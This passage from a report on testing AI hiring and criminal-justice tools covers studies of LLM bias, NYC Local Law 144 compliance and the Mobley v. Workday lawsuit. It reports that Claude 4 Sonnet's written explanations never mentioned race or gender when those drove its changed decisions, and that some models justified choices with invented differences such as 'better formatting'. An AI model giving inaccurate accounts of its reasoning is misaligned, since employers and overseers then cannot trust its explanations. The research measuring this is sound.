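The software firm can use these numbers to decide how many CVs to test. The 299 pairs in the earlier example are enough to show that a name sometimes changes the decision. With a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, about 17 pairs would produce different decisions, perhaps 12 favouring the white applicant and 5 favouring the Black applicant. But chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so the firm could not be confident about which group was at a disadvantage. The firm would need roughly 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

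Because only the name differs between CVs, this design can prove that the name caused a difference in the tool's results. This is good evidence for the firm to use in meeting its duties to examine its test data for bias and to report performance by group. The design cannot show how the tool treats real applicants, whose CVs differ in many ways. Gao and colleagues also used a prompt without a full job description or guardrails.

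#### The result depends on what the firm measures

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 public CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them old, then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. The job lists showed only a slight tilt towards management jobs for men. The recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency. A firm that checked only the suggested jobs would have missed most of these gender differences.

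The male and female versions also differed in their descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues kept this wording constant on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. Where these had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptive wording, which the ranking tool's name filter would not remove, accounted for the rest.

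*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that models prefer CVs they wrote, a bias unrelated to race or gender. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who submitted CVs written by people. The firm's test data should therefore include both model-written and human-written CVs.

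### Whether the tool finds the better applicant

A tool that scored CVs at random would treat all groups equally, so the firm also has to test accuracy. CVs for which the right answer is known are hard to find, since recruiters' past choices may reflect their prejudices.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating pairs of CVs in which one was clearly better. They collected 186 job advertisements and used two language models to write CVs that met the requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications from one CV in each pair, or added one to three that the employer preferred. Each model tested could choose either applicant or decline to choose. The table shows how often four of the nine models chose the better applicant. Each range covers the results for CVs written by the two language models.

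| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |

For most models, the great majority of errors were refusals to choose, which are less harmful than picking the weaker applicant. But a tool that must score every CV cannot refuse, so the firm needs to test its tool in the form it sells.

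Castleman and colleagues also gave the models equally qualified applicants with different names or affiliations. Most models chose one applicant in more than 10% of cases when they should have declined to choose. Some justified the choice with differences that did not exist, such as "better formatting". When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to select white men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even.

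The software firm could repeat this test on its customers' own advertisements, without hiring records or access to the model's internals. The test bears directly on the accuracy duty in Article 15. A poor result is strong evidence against the tool. Castleman and colleagues acknowledge that a good result proves less. Real applicants rarely differ so neatly, since one may have the better degree and the other more experience. When the researchers used real CVs, accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points.

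The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say it is uncertain whether anyone is developing them. A firm that finds its tool picks the better applicant in 90% of test pairs therefore has no official figure to compare that with.

### Instructions and filters against bias

The firm's system prompt tells the model to consider only skills and experience. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

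Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The anti-bias instructions stayed the same, but gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men. With a description of Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps remained when the researchers removed the diversity language from Meta's description.

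Asking the leading models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also required the top 10%.

This is a serious problem for the software firm, because each employer may want to add its own description. A test of the standard prompt would not cover the tool each customer uses. The firm could prevent customers from adding text, or repeat its tests with each customer's text. Under Article 9, which requires testing of risk measures, a test without the added text would be weak evidence that the instruction works.

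#### What a name filter leaves behind

Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs that had no names but mentioned an alumni network. Some listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. Several models favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants, again despite the anti-bias instructions. The firm's filter could delete universities too, but recruiters often need to know where someone studied.

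A recruiter could not have discovered the bias by reading the models' explanations. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent group changed, and its written explanations never mentioned race or gender. This is direct evidence that model-written explanations are a weak way to help employers interpret results.

A different safeguard worked much better. The researchers altered how open models represent race and gender internally, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting they tested. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This method requires access to the model's internals, so the software firm could use it on an open model that it runs itself, but not through an ordinary API. The firm's model provider could apply it, but the firm would then depend on the provider for one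 of its most important safeguards.

These experiments can show that an instruction fails in a particular setting, but not how often it fails for real employers, partly because most of the prompts did not include a detailed job description.

### When equally accurate tools disagree

Two tools can be equally accurate overall and still make different decisions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose two tools each make the right decision for 95% of 1,000 applicants, and their errors are unrelated. The share of applicants on whom they disagree is:

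2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

The two tools would give different results for 95 people. Each person's outcome would depend on which tool the employer bought, even though the tools have identical accuracy figures.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the Act requires providers to consider whether similarly accurate models disagree about the same person. They cite its rules on reporting performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They propose that a provider train several such models, measure how much they disagree about each individual and make that information available to deployers. A recruiter could then look more closely at the disputed cases.

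The legal argument is plausible, but the Act refers to specific persons *or groups*, so a firm could argue that figures for groups are enough. The practical proposal is harder to follow with a rented model, since the firm cannot retrain it. The firm could instead send each CV to two or three models that performed equally well in its tests. Disagreement would identify doubtful cases but would not show which model was right.

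#### Arbitrary results that a group comparison misses

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied a similar problem in CV summaries. Four models produced nearly a million summaries of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Two judge models then scored the applicants in a hiring simulation. When the judges saw only the sentence assessing the applicant's suitability, the differences between racial and gender groups were negligible. But changing the name still moved the applicant across a pass mark in about 9% of comparisons with one judge and 10% with the other. With the full summary, the figure was about 4% for both.

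An audit that compared only groups' shortlisting rates would have found nothing wrong, because the changes helped and harmed each group about equally. But an applicant rejected because of her name would still have received an arbitrary decision. The finding also matters for recruiters who ask an office assistant to summarise CVs, although the experiment used synthetic CVs and had models judge them.

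Nghiem and colleagues found that simply rerunning a request can identify many of the unstable cases. When a new name greatly changed the evaluative wording, rerunning the request with the same name also changed it greatly in 72% to 88% of cases. The firm could therefore score each CV twice and send those with unstable results to a recruiter, without needing to know any applicant's ethnic origin. The test would also give the firm evidence about accuracy for individuals.

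### How people respond to biased recommendations

Many of these safeguards depend on a recruiter correcting the tool. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well people do this. They analysed the choices that 528 people, recruited online in the United States, made in 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

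Participants saw either no recommendations, balanced recommendations, or recommendations that favoured one racial group. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control the bias exactly. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. The last column is the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white applicants.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white applicants | Participants favouring white applicants |
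|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately in favour of non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly in favour of white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Strongly in favour of non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups about equally without biased advice, but reproduced the bias almost exactly when the advice was moderately biased. Even those who described the recommendations as poor often followed them in some conditions. Earlier hiring experience made no clear difference.

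Training may help, but the evidence is weak. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The design limits what these results prove. Since the four qualified applicants were about equally good, participants lost little by following the advice. The simulated AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, and the researchers excluded the scenarios in which a participant chose that person. The experiment shows that people may fail to correct a bias between similar applicants, but not whether they would notice a tool recommending an unqualified one. Professional recruiters who have to answer for their choices might also behave differently.

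Even so, the results matter for Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a tool be able to ignore or reverse its output. Every participant could do that, and most followed the biased output anyway. A button that lets the recruiter change the ranking is therefore not evidence that human oversight works.

A recruiter who sees the tool recommend two white applicants in one batch cannot tell, even with more effort, whether it does the same in every batch. The firm or the employer has to compare groups across hundreds of decisions to notice such a pattern. The firm could also have recruiters record their own choices before they see the scores, although Wilson and colleagues did not test that safeguard.

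### Judgments about suspects and defendants

Dialect is an important source of bias in criminal justice because police and courts work with statements, messages and transcripts. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English without mentioning race. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits. Neither using larger models nor training with human feedback eliminated this bias.

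Later models have the same weakness. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models rated the African American English tweets worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps generally grew when a model saw both tweets together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase.

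*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports lower ratings for professional tone, education and hireability in all 19 models tested, although the hireability gap was statistically significant in only 14. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) finds that models link African American English with threat and unreliability, but it measures probabilities inside the models, not their decisions.

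A model that favours Black-sounding names may therefore still give lower ratings to text in a Black dialect, so a provider cannot use a test of names as evidence that its tool assesses witness statements fairly. The provider would need to test the tool on the same statement in different dialects, and might reduce the bias by having the model assess statements one at a time. These studies cannot show how often a police tool would treat a suspect unfairly, since most of them measure ratings of short texts.

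#### Sentencing and appeals

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used cases closer to actual court decisions. It tested 16 models on 177,100 case descriptions, produced by taking 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changing facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. In the main test, changing such a fact altered the outcome in more than 15% of cases on average, and 14 of 15 models showed systematic bias. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months.

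Models that predicted real court sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, probably partly because the real sentences are biased too. For example, when the defendant's sex affected a model's sentence, the model was generally more lenient towards women, as earlier research had found with human decision-makers. A provider that measures accuracy against past judgments may therefore improve its results by reproducing unequal treatment, which makes the choice of test data especially important under Articles 10 and 15. The experiment mostly used small and medium-sized models without advanced reasoning, so stronger models may make smaller errors.

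Two other experiments compare models with people. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal previously given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent however sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant, whereas the portrayal influenced the judges. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. Prestige influenced the models less than it does people, but the models had a stronger tendency than people to treat victims as morally good.

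These results are a fair reason not to assume a human judge would be less biased. They also show that a provider cannot test for bias in general, because a model may be unaffected by one irrelevant influence and give too much weight to another. No working judge or police officer received AI advice in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about whether human oversight works in those settings.

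### When the model changes

The firm's first assessment relies on tests of one model. Gao and colleagues show how much bias can differ between models from the same company. A positive gap indicates bias in favour of white-sounding names.

| Company | Model | Release | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
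| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points, not significant |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Meta | Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points, not significant |

Castleman and colleagues found that newer, larger models were generally better at choosing the stronger applicant, but Hu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and its fairness in criminal cases. A firm therefore cannot assume that upgrading its model will preserve or improve the results its assessment relied on.

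Fine-tuning can have similarly mixed effects. Kondapally and colleagues trained one model to rate the two dialects alike. When it rated tweets separately, the gap between the dialects narrowed for six of the twelve traits but widened for others. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap widened for eight of the twelve. A firm that fine-tunes a model to correct one bias should repeat all its tests, not only the one that revealed that bias.

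These experiments compare different models or deliberate changes. They do not measure how often a provider alters a model behind an API without changing its name.

They do help with planning for such changes. In the earlier example, the firm allowed a new model to replace the old one if no group's shortlisting rate moved by more than two percentage points. The gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names moved by 2.73 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. If one group's rate had fallen by 1.37 points and the other's had risen by the same amount, both would have stayed within the firm's limit, so the firm would need a separate limit on the gap.

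## What observation of companies shows about compliance

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and enforcement began in July 2023. Researchers and state auditors have since found few published audits and very little enforcement, but they could seldom establish that a particular employer had broken the law.

### Local Law 144 and the tools it covers

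New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

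A tool falls under the law only if it substantially assists or replaces the employer's own judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department's rules limit this to employers that do one of three things:

- rely exclusively on the tool's output;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion;
- use the output to overrule a different conclusion, including a human one.

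The software firm's ranking tool could therefore need an audit at one employer and not at another. If a recruiter opens only CVs that score 80 or more, the employer is relying on the score alone. If she reads every CV and counts the score as one of several equal factors, the law does not apply. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can properly claim to be outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. That exemption is generous, because people in the experiment still copied a biased recommendation when they could see all the CVs.

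The duties fall on the employer, even though a vendor usually built the tool and neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect the model. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose an employer's tool selects 48 of 200 applicants in group A and 90 of 300 in group B:

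- Group A: 48 / 200 = 24%
- Group B: 90 / 300 = 30%
- Impact ratio for group A: 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Group A's ratio is exactly 0.80, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had selected one fewer person from that group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and comply, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

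If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a disparity in who is shortlisted, because employers shortlist from the top of the ranking and the median is in the middle. In the earlier example with 500 men and 500 women, a cut-off of 70 shortlisted women at 60% of the men's rate. If 260 of those men and 240 of the women scored above the median, the published ratio would be 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92.

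The audit covers only sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 without affecting the published figures.

### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. Each student searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

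| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both audit results and notices. The figures do not show that about 95% of employers ignored the law. An employer might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, posted them where the students did not look, or sent its notices by email. Some of these would be breaches and others would not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

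The compliance rate depends on how many employers the law covers, which is unknown. If only the 14 employers that posted audits while advertising jobs in the city used a covered tool, every covered employer in that group met the publication duty. If 200 of the 267 used one, 7% met it. The study's data cannot narrow this range.

The researchers also contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. Because of the law, one company that used such tools elsewhere had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so there was no audit to find.

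The sample consists mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city has no public repository, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, including some tool vendors. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group.

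In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results measure different things, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if any of them is below 0.8.

Published results may also make the tools look better than they are. Auditors told researchers in a companion study to *Null Compliance* that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant sue, and the company's lawyers may consider that a bigger risk than the city's fine. Withholding poor results would explain why the published ones are mostly favourable, although the interviews cannot show how often it happens.

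Missing data makes even honest figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the example above, suppose there were another 50 applicants of unknown race:

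- Lowest rate for group A: 48 / (200 + 50) = 19.2%, a ratio of 0.64
- Highest rate for group A: (48 + 50) / (200 + 50) = 39.2%, a ratio of 1.31

The disadvantage behind the published figure of 0.80 could be serious or nonexistent. Under an assumption about the unknown applicants that Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%.

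Some audits provided no evidence about the tool. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor filled in the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the result.

The law required an independent auditor for all of this work. Independence removes one conflict of interest, but it does not help much if the auditor has poor data and no standard to apply. The same would be true of an outside body that assessed the software firm's tool in the EU.

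### The Comptroller's review and enforcement since

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results on 2 December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The low number does not show that applicants were satisfied, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

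The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and it identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and about the data. None of these is a proven breach. Because all 32 companies had published audits, neither review measured how many employers had failed to publish a required audit. In its newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), which also covers this review, the Office of the New York State Comptroller acknowledges that the department had trouble identifying breaches by employers that did not disclose their use of AI.

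The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. As Timko and Schmidt explain, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews of audits, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported breaches. The department can therefore get better at checking employers that publish audits while still missing many that don't.

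The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection may be changing its approach to enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Commissioner Sam Levine, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which requires a study of how these tools affect employees. But as of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144.

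### How much model makers disclose

A firm that assesses its own hiring tool also depends on what the model provider discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, from the sources of training data to the enforcement of usage policies. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

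The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It fell in 2025 partly because the researchers changed many of the items and added companies, but also because some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power it used for training.

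An overall score is a poor guide for the software firm, because the Index also counts items such as water use and the company's organisation chart. These are the items most relevant to assessing the ranking tool:

| Item in the Index | Why the software firm needs it |
|---|---|
| Languages and subject areas in the training data | To decide where to test more heavily, for example on Finnish CVs |
| Risk evaluations, with enough detail to repeat them | To see whether the provider tested for discrimination, and how |
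| Overlap between training data and test questions | To judge whether good test results reflect ability or memorised answers |
| Effect of the provider's own safeguards | To avoid relying on a safeguard that does not work |
| Versioning rules and change log | To know when a new model version requires new tests |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | To check whether the provider allows hiring |

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Most companies published evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

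A low score on the Index is not evidence of a breach of the AI Act. The Index measures what companies tell the public, whereas Article 53 lets a model provider give its documentation privately to the companies that build on its model. A firm with a contract may therefore receive more information than Wan and colleagues could see. But before it chooses a model, the firm may have only public information to compare.

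### Who signed the code of practice

Signing the EU's code of practice is a public commitment to document a model in a particular way. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories that had accepted the full code, including its transparency chapter. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are Writer, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Cohere, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Aleph Alpha and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency duties. When the first signatures came in, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign.

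The table combines the Commission's list with the three groups in the Index.

| Group in the Index | Average score | Signed the transparency chapter | Did not sign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 78 | IBM, Writer | AI21 Labs |
| Middle | 36 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta |
| Bottom | 15 | Mistral | Midjourney, xAI |

Signatories scored slightly higher on average, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. But Mistral is in the bottom group despite signing, and AI21 Labs is in the top group without having signed. The software firm can therefore use a signature to determine which form to ask for, but not to predict how useful the answers will be. The Index also appeared only months after the code, too early to measure any lasting effect.

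### Lessons for self-assessment in the EU

Companies in the EU will also make the first decision about whether the high-risk rules apply to them. They will have less freedom than employers in New York, because under the Commission's draft guidelines the rules still cover a ranking tool when a human reviews its output. A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must also register the system, so outsiders can see the claim and challenge it.

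But a provider that believes its product falls entirely outside the listed uses registers nothing, and neither does an employer that has become a provider without realising it. A researcher who searches the EU database in 2028 and does not find a company will face the same uncertainty as the students in New York. To find such cases, an authority will have to look beyond the database and the complaints it receives.

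There is little direct evidence of how companies will classify their systems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers and deployers for its 2025 study. These interviews can show what companies misunderstand, but no Annex III duty applied at the time, and a company may change its answer once a high-risk classification costs it money. By contrast, the 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues the law did not apply to them were discussing a law already in force, although nobody checked whether they were right.

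New York's published figures also let outsiders find faults that the department had missed. Under internal control, the software firm's test results will stay in a file that outsiders generally cannot read. The firm therefore has one less reason to hide a bad result, since the result will not become public and invite lawsuits. But if an authority checks the file carelessly, nobody else is likely to notice.

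The EU's larger fines might produce better compliance, but this depends on the company. A violation that lasts all year could cost an employer in New York up to 365 × $1,500, or $547,500. In the earlier examples, the EU maximum was €240,000 for the software firm and €60 million for the large retailer. The maximum EU fine is therefore much higher than New York's for large companies, but may be lower for the firms that build many of the tools.

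## Cases and disputes in hiring

Because public authorities have rarely enforced rules on hiring software, applicants have gone to court themselves. The most important case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which US job applicants are suing a software vendor rather than the employers that rejected them. The court has ruled several times on what the applicants may argue, but it has not decided whether the software discriminates.

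### What the applicants allege against Workday

Workday sells HR software, including a platform that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. One job had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing for that employer. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

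Mobley's CV gives 1995 as his graduation year and lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and can infer age and race from such details.

His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. He may ask to revive them if evidence of intent emerges.

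### How a vendor can be an employer's "agent"

US discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The court agreed that Mobley had not described an employment agency, which finds candidates for employers, because he had found the jobs himself. But it let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin's reasoning had four steps:

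1. **Statutory text.** The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination each define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. **Delegated function.** Other appeals courts had held outside companies liable as agents when an employer handed them one of its traditional functions, such as running staff benefits. Deciding which applicants advance is also such a function.
3. **Participation in the decision.** The software must do more than apply the employer's criteria. Workday's tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.
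4. **Automation.** The laws do not distinguish between handing the function to a person and handing it to software.

Lin also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer would not know, so it could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agency liability, nobody else would be liable either.

The ruling does not make every software company an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is its agent. On this reasoning, a software firm would not become an employer's agent because its ranking tool applied the employer's own rule that drivers must have a licence. A cut-off score of 80 chosen by the employer is different, because the tool produced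 the scores.

#### Objections to the theory

Workday relied on *Miller*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin answered that *Miller* protected people with limited resources, whose employers already controlled them closely. Workday is a large company, and Mobley did not allege that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools.

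*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, grounds agency theory in the common law, under which an agent acts subject to the principal's control. An employer can hardly direct a scoring system that it cannot inspect. Chang replies that a right of control is enough even if the employer rarely uses it, and that employers can reconfigure the features, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. The right to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since a customer can end almost any service contract. The ability to reconfigure and override is better evidence, but it also supports Workday's claim that the employer makes the decision.

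Another objection is based on *Loper Bright*, in which the Supreme Court ruled, two weeks before Lin's ruling, that courts no longer have to defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley's agency theory in a brief, and in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. If the theory depended on the EEOC's view, it would now be harder to defend.

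Chang argues that Lin's decision never depended on deference. Lin relied on the statutes' wording and earlier cases. When Congress leaves a common-law term such as "agent" undefined, courts normally give it its common-law meaning, and *Loper Bright* strengthens that approach. Chang's argument answers the point about deference well, but using the common-law meaning makes the question of control harder to avoid.

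Vendors may also argue that the liability would severely damage their industry. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced this liability for decades, and that vendors can share the cost with customers by contract, although Colorado's new law voids some such terms.

### The age discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants must join individually. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through the platform from 24 September 2020. They are included only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Lin excluded people screened only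 on criteria the employer had selected.

Chang describes the collective as covering about 1.1 billion applications. That number is Workday's estimate of all applications rejected through its platform, and Lin noted that it did not reflect the limits in her definition. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined.

Workday said its tools could not reject anyone without some action by the employer. Lin replied that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting and reports a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match. Someone with a "low" result could belong to the collective even if a recruiter made the final decision.

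Chang's version of the theory is narrower here than Lin's definition of the collective. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations, but generally not if they treat them as one input among several. Lin held that, at this early stage, differences in how much weight employers gave the recommendations did not prevent a collective. If Chang's test is right, how each employer used the recommendations could matter at trial, which helps Workday's argument that the applicants' claims are too different to hear together.

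#### The customer list

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to features from HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought the year before. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology, but Lin defined the collective by what the software does in the hiring process. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that Lin also told the parties to agree on when Workday would produce a list of customers that had switched on HiredScore's AI features.

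Chang explains that Workday could leave a customer off the list only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates. Each employer's settings therefore become evidence, even though the applicants have not sued any employer. Workday could also use a record of which customer used which feature, and when, as evidence.

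### The rulings of 2026

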